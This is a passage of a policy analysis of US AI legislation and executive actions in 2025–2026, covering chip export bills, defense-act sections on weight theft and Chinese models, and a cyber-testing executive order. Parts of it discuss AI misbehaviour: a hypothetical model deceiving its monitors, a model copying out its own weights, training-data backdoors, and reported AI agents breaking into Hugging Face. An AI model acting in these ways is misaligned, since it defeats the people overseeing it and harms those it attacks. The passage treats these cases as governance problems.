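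Abiri is arguing against deregulation rather than narrow content. If his account were complete, a security frame would produce fewer rules of every kind. That would make it hard to explain the chip bills, which would impose strict limits on Nvidia, one of the most valuable American companies. A modified version of his account works better, in which the frame favors rules that hold back a rival and counts against rules that might slow American developers. Such a frame would favor an export ban over an annual safety audit of OpenAI, even if the audit would make the country safer.

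Abiri thinks something comparable happened in Beijing. China's final July 2023 rules on generative AI services kept the draft's content controls and security assessments but dropped its blanket licensing requirement, the part most likely to slow Chinese companies. He treats the Chinese evidence as circumstantial because outsiders see little of how Beijing makes these decisions.

### What policy texts associate with safety

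The comparative study by Guo and Zhang gives some quantitative evidence on how governments talk about AI. It uses official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, covering 2023 to 2025. For each jurisdiction, it builds a network of important terms, linking those that tend to appear within 15 words or fused phrases of each other.

To measure the strength of a link, the study uses normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For terms x and y,

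NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y),

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in about 1% of windows and score 0. If they appeared together in 5%, they would score about 0.54. Terms that always appear together score 1.

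In the EU texts, the term most closely associated with safety is "health", at 0.517. In the US texts it is "robustness", at 0.383, followed by "reliability", while "security" scores only 0.154. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is most closely associated with "stability", at 0.242. Guo and Zhang conclude that although the three governments use similar words, the EU certifies a product, the US manages the reliability of a system, and China protects social order.

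In the study's US network, privacy is also linked to 17 of 49 other terms, and discrimination and security to 12 each. Privacy appears 72 times in the US texts, discrimination 49 times and security 25 times. On these figures, American AI policy in general was not preoccupied with national security. If societal harms are prominent in general policy documents but scarce in the defense act, the choice of bill probably matters more than any national tendency to see AI as a threat.

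That inference is tentative. The US documents the study names include President Biden's AI order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, so the corpus partly reflects a policy that no longer exists. The corpus is also so small that "finance" is among the most influential terms in the US network despite appearing only six times. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do and that the study covers only a short period. More importantly, the study doesn't compare bills that passed with bills that failed, so it cannot show that security framing narrows a law.

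### GAIN and preemption in 2025

The GAIN AI Act is a good test of the security label because it met most of the requirements. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Its supporters called it a victory for competitiveness and national security. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate adopted it as an amendment to the defense bill in October 2025. Negotiators then left it out of the final text, after opposition from Nvidia and the White House.

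The same text did restrict American investment in advanced technology in China, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Both measures named China and had bipartisan support, but only the investment restriction survived. A security label is therefore not enough to keep a measure in the bill, and it can't explain why one was kept and the other dropped.

Preemption of state AI laws failed in the same talks despite President Trump's support. Its supporters also cited the race with China, arguing that American companies could not compete under 50 sets of rules. But preemption had a weak connection to defense and gave defense agencies nothing to run. It also faced strong opposition in both parties, including from Republicans in state governments, who did not want to lose their own laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise eventually said leaders were looking for another bill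 to put it in.

These failures also count against the strongest version of Abiri's argument. If talk of national survival made deregulation nearly irresistible, as he suggests, preemption should have done better with a president's support.

Supporters of a proposal that plausibly belongs in the defense bill can at least try again the next year. The fiscal 2025 act did not restrict outbound investment and required only a monitoring plan and a report, but the fiscal 2026 act included restrictions. Chip controls failed in the fiscal 2026 talks and returned in a stronger form for fiscal 2027. The chance to try again each year may help supporters of security measures more than the national-security label itself does.

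### The chip bills and the FRONTIER Act in 2026

By July 14, 2026, the three chip bills were in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the defense bill, according to a press report that Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). Their place was not yet secure, because Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the whole bill over its cost and the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with a Senate text that was still the committee's.

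Scott gave his approval on December 3. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills, and Eastland reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the talks, that the bills had changed little. One change helped makers of chip equipment, which would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

The negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, though people involved expected it within days. Clearance therefore made passage likely but not certain. The administration usually presses for last changes at this stage, and GAIN had failed at the same point. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that leaders were considering combining the defense bill with a government funding bill, which would make it even harder to vote against any single provision.

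The FRONTIER Act, a public-safety measure, was meanwhile still in committee. Its progress can't be compared directly with that of the security measures, because it was not competing for the same place. Obernolte wanted to recombine it with the rest of his AI package for a separate vote in December.

The other bills in that package better show how legislation fared on the separate route. Bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If bills on research and teacher training also stalled, the FRONTIER Act's delay is poor evidence that Congress objected to its safety rules. Offering the act's clause on loss of control as an amendment to a defense bill would test that more directly.

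### Party control, the White House, lobbying and the Nvidia scandal

Party control doesn't explain why chip measures failed in 2025 but were cleared in 2026, because Republicans held both chambers in both years and the House committee votes on the chip bills were lopsided. Party control may explain more about the FRONTIER Act. In September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan had a good reason to wait for a friendlier majority in January instead of accepting a weaker bill in December.

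The outcomes of the chip cases fit the White House's position well. It opposed GAIN, which failed. By contrast, Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, said in a press release that the bill would write the administration's own January 2026 export rule into law. He had an interest in saying so, but American Compass also described the bill as codifying existing restrictions, and Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation the bill targets. The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July. This explanation has limits, because presidential support didn't save preemption. The White House seems able to block a provision in the closing talks, but not to push through one that many legislators dislike.

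Lobbying probably contributed to GAIN's defeat. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Yet much of the technology industry also opposed the three bills of 2026. Those bills had organized support from American Compass and Heritage Action on the right, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* includes the last group's endorsement, in a statement by Rocco. That group had also backed GAIN, so its support can't explain the different result. Nvidia may have had less to lose by then, because it had stopped selling its H200 chips to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from there.

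The Nvidia scandal is the most dramatic of these explanations, but it came late. On October 29 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former data-center executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and was reinstated 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues say the reinstatement added momentum to the chip bills, and Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, voiced support for chip restrictions in the defense bill. By then the bills had cleared the House committee at least six months earlier and had been in the Senate manager's amendment for more than three months. The scandal cannot explain how they got that far, though it may well have made them harder to remove at the end.

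## Rules against weight theft and Chinese access

Most of the AI measures that get through this selection share a threat model in which the attacker is a foreign adversary, usually China. The adversary wants either to obtain the trained weights, chips, data or capital that American companies use to build frontier models, or to place its own models inside American government systems, where they could leak information or fail at a bad moment.

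Measures outside the defense bill also fit this description. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that pushes the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while protecting frontier models and data centers from foreign theft, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Kraus describes a Justice Department program meant to stop adversaries from using Americans' bulk personal data to develop AI. The fiscal 2026 defense act authorized $150 million a year for two years for the Treasury to administer its limits on investment in China.

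The American developer is a potential victim in this threat model, so the obvious duty to impose is guarding what it has. The threat model doesn't cover cases where the developer's own model is the danger.

### Section 1513 and the weights the Pentagon buys

Only one of the fiscal 2026 act's two main provisions on theft can bind a private company. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical-security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to amend the Pentagon's contracting rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it.

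The duty applies to any company that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. It would cover a cloud provider that stores a model for the Pentagon, even if the provider had no part in building the model, but not a developer with no Pentagon business.

The framework's long list of things to protect includes source code, model weights, training methods, training data and the software developers use to test whether a system is trustworthy. The framework must address theft, accidental exposure, tampering, counterfeit parts and data poisoning, and include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents. Its clause on insider threats mentions only the Pentagon's own workforce, so it could cover a disloyal engineer at an AI company only under the general instruction to address "all relevant aspects" of security.

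The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, because skilled attackers want those most. At the top level, contractors would need protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's intelligence and military command networks.

These requirements could spread beyond the Pentagon's copies. If a company sells the same model to the Pentagon and to the public, a thief can take the weights from either place, so guarding only one makes little sense. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC For AI?* (2026), expects the Pentagon's buying power to influence security standards in the general market. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists the section as a success, which shows that a group campaigning for AI safeguards can value a rule about preventing theft.

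Section 1513 sets no penalty of its own for a contractor that fails to comply. The consequences would come from the contract, and the most serious would probably be losing Pentagon work. A defense supplier would take that threat seriously, but a company with hundreds of millions of consumer subscribers might not.

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security. The statute lets him decide how to balance the two, and Secretary Pete Hegseth had made his preference fairly clear by January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote his AI strategy memo, in which he insists that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They doubt that the Pentagon will weigh the two sides rigorously unless Congress keeps asking.

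Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing processes so they could bring in the newest models quickly, but Section 1513 sets no deadline for establishing the security framework. It required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees, due on June 16, 2026.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon met even that date, since the law doesn't require it to publish the update. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming and advised experts to look for chances to comment on it. Crowell & Moring cite as a precedent the Pentagon's existing security certification for contractors, CMMC, which began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final only in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, contractors wouldn't have to meet section 1513's standards until about the end of 2031.

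### Section 6601 and the NSA's guidance

The other theft provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), puts a duty only on the Director of the National Security Agency. He must develop guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. It has to identify three things:

- weaknesses in advanced AI technologies, especially those that ordinary cybersecurity doesn't address;
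- the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary most if it got access to them;
- ways to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

Companies can ignore the guidance without penalty. The Director must "publish" it, but he decides which agencies, researchers and companies should get it, and he can issue it at a classified level. The section also sets no deadline. If the public had seen nothing by the end of 2026, the NSA might still have given a classified version to a few laboratories.

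The stated purpose is also limited to hostile states, so it doesn't cover a criminal gang that steals weights to sell them, although much of the same advice would help there too.

The Director may work with willing companies on "artificial intelligence model safety and security", and may provide computing resources for the work. That phrase is broad enough that a developer worried about deceptive behavior in its own model could presumably ask for help. But developers don't have to ask, and the NSA could refuse.

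A related bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, suggests what a broader provision might have looked like. It would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by "threat actors", which need not be states. According to MeriTalk, the playbook would also explore when federal oversight of highly advanced AI might be necessary. Section 6601 includes the theft guidance but not the question about oversight. If its drafters worked from the bill, this would be a small example of a security measure becoming narrower on its way into the defense act, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they did.

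### The Harrigan amendment

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a more ambitious amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced models, and the main insights behind them, from states and other well-resourced adversaries. The officer would also define which models would gravely threaten the country if an adversary stole them, and could draw on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets to do so.

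The amendment would also have the Pentagon assess whether to run its own centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence. The study would cover the chain of command, the size and location of the site, and its defenses against Chinese espionage. Such a project would go much further than guarding private companies' models. Moving the work to a military site makes sense if theft is the main danger, but it would also give the Pentagon control of a technology that may itself be dangerous.

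Harrigan's text mentions that second danger. It lists "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the capabilities that the Pentagon should track. It would also require training on alignment and control for senior officers, and standards for the Pentagon's specialist staff that include expertise in alignment research. This contradicts a strong version of the omission claim. But the duties would all fall on the Pentagon, whose officials would read the companies' own safety frameworks without any power to change them.

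Harrigan submitted the text to the Rules Committee, and it may be among the many amendments the committee blocked. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* covers the main technology provisions but doesn't mention Harrigan's initiative, which suggests it wasn't included but is far from proof. The article also lists a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, limited to the Pentagon's own systems.

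### Chinese models in Pentagon systems

The act also covers the reverse danger, in which an adversary supplies the model. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gave the Pentagon 30 days from enactment to order the removal from its systems and devices of AI made by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies linked to High Flyer. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, compares the ban to the one on Huawei equipment in the 2019 defense act.

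Section 1532 is narrower than the Congressional Research Service's summary, which describes it as prohibiting AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. For companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Secretary only had to consider issuing guidance, within the same 30 days. He could name a company based in an adversary country, under such a country's influence or on certain government lists, if he decided that its AI was a risk to national security. A model from Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, is therefore not banned unless the Secretary acts.

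The Secretary can waive even the DeepSeek ban case by case for research, security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, and "mission critical functions", a category that could cover a great deal.

Section 1532 also leaves unclear what counts as DeepSeek's AI. The company has published the weights of its main models, so an American firm can download a copy, retrain it and sell the result under another name. The section covers "successor" AI but doesn't specify whether a modified copy is DeepSeek's product or the American firm's, so a contractor would have to ask the Pentagon or decide for itself.

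Section 1532 bans models based on who made them. If a DeepSeek model and an American model invented sources in intelligence summaries at the same rate, the ban would remove only the DeepSeek model. That makes sense if the worry is a hidden instruction from Beijing, but the American model would still invent sources.

### What the chip bills would require

Access also depends on chips. The three bills that congressional leaders cleared for the fiscal 2027 defense act would regulate how chips are made, sold, and tracked after sale, with each bill covering a different step.

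The Senate version of U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would restrict chip sales by requiring a license to send advanced data-center chips to any entity that is located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about the level of Nvidia's H200, scores 16,000, and one that performs 4,500 trillion scores 36,000.

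A chip scoring 4,800 or more would need a license, and the Commerce Department would have to deny a license for any chip scoring 21,000 or more. So the H200 might still be sold with permission, but chips of the newer Blackwell generation could not be sold. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the department would have to deny licenses at 4,800 or more. Otherwise Nvidia could avoid mandatory denial by designing a new chip for China that scored 20,900.

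A license would be hard to get. At least 30 days before approving one, Commerce would have to send the application to two congressional committees and certify, among other things, that the buyer has not supported and will not support the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern. Commerce probably could not certify that about a company on the Pentagon's own list. The original House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), also let Congress block a license by joint resolution. The corresponding clause of the Senate bill keeps only the waiting period.

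Reports disagree on how long the ban would last in the version for the defense bill. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Both could be partly right, because the House and Senate bills put no end date on their restrictions but let Commerce change the technical thresholds after a delay, 18 months in the House bill and 24 in the Senate's. If the final text works the same way, the ban would have no end date, but Commerce could adjust it after 18 months.

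A rule about sales doesn't cover the rental of chips in foreign data centers, so the version for the defense bill includes language from Senator Dave McCormick on remote access. Commerce's November rule already restricts such rentals. It also requires a license when Chinese companies hire foreign manufacturers such as Samsung or TSMC to make advanced chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, then canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

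The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips after they are sold abroad, to prevent their diversion to China. The burden would fall on Nvidia, AMD and other exporters.

The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking equipment that companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan may sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. After a set period, the administration would have to apply the controls to foreign companies even if their governments had not agreed. This would give allies a reason to agree early, although some may resent Washington deciding what their companies can sell.

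None of the three bills would regulate what an American developer does with a chip at home. The original House bill on sales comes closest. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from some licensing rules when they send chips to other countries and keep control of them. To qualify, a company would need physical security, cybersecurity and controls on remote access, with a yearly audit or attestation. The audit would not have to cover how an AI developer's models behave.

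### The licensing figures and the industry's objections

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export-license records that are normally confidential. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had requested.

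The share of requested chips that was approved varied by buyer. Tencent got all 150,000 of the chips requested for it, Baidu all 43,000 and the carmaker BYD all 4,000, while Alibaba got 75,000 out of 948,950, according to the Turkish news report *Brian Mast, Çin'e 879 binden fazla Nvidia ve AMD çip ihracatı onayını* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

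According to the records, the approved orders had not shipped, and Nvidia stressed that the licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, even though press reports cited in the records described diversion risks at some of the firms that might install the chips.

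These figures suggest that a security frame does not reliably produce strict limits on China. The same administration that told its agencies to guard frontier models had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for companies that the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military. The Senate's OVERWATCH text would cancel existing licenses of this kind, so the bill is partly a way for Congress to overrule the president's department.

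The industry has objected to such rules. Jim Banks, who sponsored the earlier GAIN AI Act, said Jensen Huang called it "detrimental" to the United States, though Huang told the Senate in December that he didn't recall saying so. Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument became harder to make on November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own software for tracking the location of chips. The companies also have revenue at stake. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

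A more interesting objection is that export controls push China to build its own chips, costing America revenue and leverage. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to study whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips. But the bill's ban on the most powerful chips would apply whatever the study found.

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act mostly argue for it in military terms. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls advanced chips the foundation of future militaries. His group also wants safeguards on American developers, but he doesn't make that part of his argument for the bill.

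### When the American model is the problem

Suppose an American developer discovers that its newest model has been deceiving the people who monitor it. Nobody has stolen the model, and no Chinese company is involved. The table lists the developer's duties under each rule.

| Rule | Who has duties | What the developer must do about its deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Pentagon AI contractors, once the framework exists | Perhaps report an incident, if the Pentagon has acquired the model and its procedures cover such behavior |
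| Section 6601 | The NSA Director | Nothing |
| Section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Nothing |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip exporters and the Commerce Department | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act | Chip exporters | Nothing |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking equipment | Nothing |

The entry for section 1513 depends on how the Pentagon writes its framework. Congress asked for incident reporting as part of security management, and an official could read that to include models that evade their monitors, or only break-ins. The section requires contractors to protect the software that tests a model's trustworthiness, but it doesn't require them to run the tests.

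Security rules could catch some misalignment in one way, through a serious standard against tampering. To detect whether a saboteur has poisoned a model's training data so that the model misbehaves on a certain signal, the developer has to look for hidden behavior, and a good search might also find deception that the model picked up by accident in training. But if the developer then learned that no saboteur was responsible, the standard might not require a repair, because the problem would no longer be tampering.

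Protecting weights also helps with misalignment, even when the drafters had only spies in mind, because a developer with the only copies of a faulty model can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The developer can't fix a stolen copy, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have no effect on one stored on a server in Shenzhen.

Some barriers against weight theft also work against the model itself. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the data center allows outgoing traffic of one gigabyte a second, someone could copy them out in about 17 minutes. With a limit of ten megabytes a second, it would take almost 28 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. The limit works the same way whether the weights are being copied by a Chinese intelligence officer, a bribed employee or the model itself.

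The third benefit, extra time for safety work, is more disputable. A developer that expects a rival to steal its model has less reason to delay a release for safety tests, because the rival might use the model anyway. Better security makes such a delay more worthwhile, and chip controls might do the same by slowing Chinese developers down. But neither kind of rule requires American companies to spend the extra time on safety. The companies seem at least as likely to use it to extend their lead, since section 1513 treats slower development as a drawback and the Pentagon's leadership prizes speed.

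Weight security also does little to stop a model from causing harm while its weights stay in place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so over network connections and didn't need to move their weights out of OpenAI. Protecting the weight files alone would not have helped, but tight limits on those connections, which a good security standard would include, might have stopped them.

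## Tests limited to cyber and weapons capabilities

Officials who want to review dangerous models before release need to know what a model can do, which a company doesn't need to know to guard the model's weights. One tool for this is a capability threshold. Officials choose a hazard, such as hacking, and specialists build a test for it, such as 100 simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. An official then sets a cutoff, say 70 successful break-ins, and the rule covers every model that reaches it.

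The hazard a test measures matters more than where the test sets its cutoff. If the cutoff is breaking into 70 networks, a model that breaks into 69 escapes review although it is practically as good at hacking. Officials can deal with that by lowering the cutoff. But a model that hacks badly and can talk an amateur through growing a pathogen would escape at almost any cutoff, because the test measures only hacking skill.

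Tests limited to cyber and weapons capabilities can miss models that are dangerous in other ways. The computing threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead covers too much, because computing power is a crude sign of danger and any cutoff will include some harmless models. But a computing threshold doesn't require lawmakers to name hazards in advance, so the developer of a model with an unforeseen danger still has the law's general duties.

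### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up a cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. Defense was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The departments had to consult the president's cyber and science advisers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

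The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that reaches the threshold, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the order's text covers fewer risks than the usual list of security concerns.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision instead of NIST. It also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

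A developer that wants to take part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development qualifies.
2. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

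The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on March 31 and to everyone on May 1, the government's access could begin on March 1. The order doesn't specify what officials should test beyond cyber skill, and it gives them no power to delay the release. It also disclaims mandatory licensing, but this was a small concession because, as Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute.

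An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the administration delayed the signing while officials argued over how to balance oversight with innovation, according to Mondaq. The cut to 30 days made the review lighter but didn't change which hazards it covered, so it is poor evidence that the order's subject narrowed. At most, reviewers with 90 days would have had more time to notice problems they weren't looking for.

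Timing may explain the order's exclusive focus on hacking better than security framing does. The process began after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, as Adam Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If Anthropic had instead announced a model that could design pathogens, the same officials might well have written a biological benchmark.

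### The August framework and open-weight models

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Officials briefed selected companies on August 4. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Accounts of its contents therefore come from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

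According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. "National-security risks" could easily include help with a biological weapon as well as hacking. The other conditions narrow the coverage, so companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, even if one of their models can hack well enough to do real damage.

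Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which gives reviewers something similar to what customers will use. But a developer may run a model internally for months before then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent that attack.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and adds that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The executive order makes no exception for them, so an open model with strong enough hacking capabilities could have qualified. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later.

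The cyber hazard alone doesn't easily explain this exemption. If two models have the same hacking score, the open one is arguably more dangerous, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users quickly turn an open model into thousands of variants, so a test of the original could be out of date within days. He also thinks slowing American open models would help China.

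The point about variants is a good reason not to rely on one test, but a weaker reason to skip it, because no one can withhold the model after publication. If competition with China is the reason for the exemption, a security argument has narrowed coverage of a security hazard. The exemption may also have a commercial explanation. Mitchell notes that Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models and that Jensen Huang met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing.

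A voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for two advanced ones, Kimi K3 and Qwen.

The government has also acted outside the voluntary system. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The models were unavailable for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner considers the result a de facto licensing system.

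If he is right, officials have more power over releases than the order's text suggests, and they could presumably use it against hazards other than hacking. The Anthropic case is not an example of this, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the suspended model as having advanced cyber capabilities.

### The 2024 bill

The idea of restricting tests to a few security hazards predates 2026. In December 2024, members of Congress introduced a bill with much stronger powers and an explicit limit on their use. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to users in the United States, if they were general-purpose or designed for work in fields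 such as biology, nuclear development or hacking.

Before deploying such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation that the office had designed and submit the results. The office could then take up to 90 days to review them and prohibit deployment if it found serious risks that the developer had not done enough to reduce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have faced up to 10 years in prison. Publishing a model's weights counted as deployment, so open models had no exemption.

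Coverage was fairly broad, because a large general-purpose model would qualify even if it was poor at hacking. The office's powers over such a model were more limited. Its standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, could "only address" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A separate clause barred the office from requiring developers to test for any other risk. The office could prohibit a model only because of those five risks.

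Most laws are narrow because their drafters never mention the other hazards, but here the drafters stated the restriction explicitly, so it can't be an oversight. Their stated aims suggest they chose it because they wanted the government to address extreme risks while American industry kept its advantage over foreign adversaries and new companies could still enter the market.

The bill also defined danger by how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm, which suits only some hazards. The office would first estimate a person's ability to create one of the five threats without a frontier model, and developers would then test how much their model increased the risk. For example, if 5 out of 100 trained volunteers can complete a difficult laboratory step on their own and 20 out of 100 can do so with the model's help, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Red-teaming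 could cover "undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to the five threats.

The one exception would have been a requirement that the office study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years and report to Congress. The office could have used such a study to warn about deceptive models, but it could not have acted on the warning unless Congress changed the law.

Although the bill never passed, its severe penalties and compulsory reviews count against the idea that security framing always produces weak rules. The bill better supports the claim that security framing narrows which hazards the rules cover, because it combined those powers with a short, closed list of hazards.

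### CAISI's mandate after June 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, the government's own testing body, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the old institute had worked to define the risks inherent in AI systems and develop guidance for reducing them. CAISI would focus more on AI's commercial potential while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

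The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's new tasks included identifying capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It would also study foreign AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with testing models.

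MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The institute did keep its access to models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had provided for access to major new models before and after release, and in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the title of NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the purpose more narrowly, as national security testing. The Congressional Research Service also sees an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats.

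CAISI's mandate is looser than the 2024 bill because the phrase "such as" doesn't bar CAISI from studying deception if its staff can present it as a national security risk. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) is similarly open. It would provide for voluntary evaluations of risks to national or economic security, "including" cyber and weapons threats.

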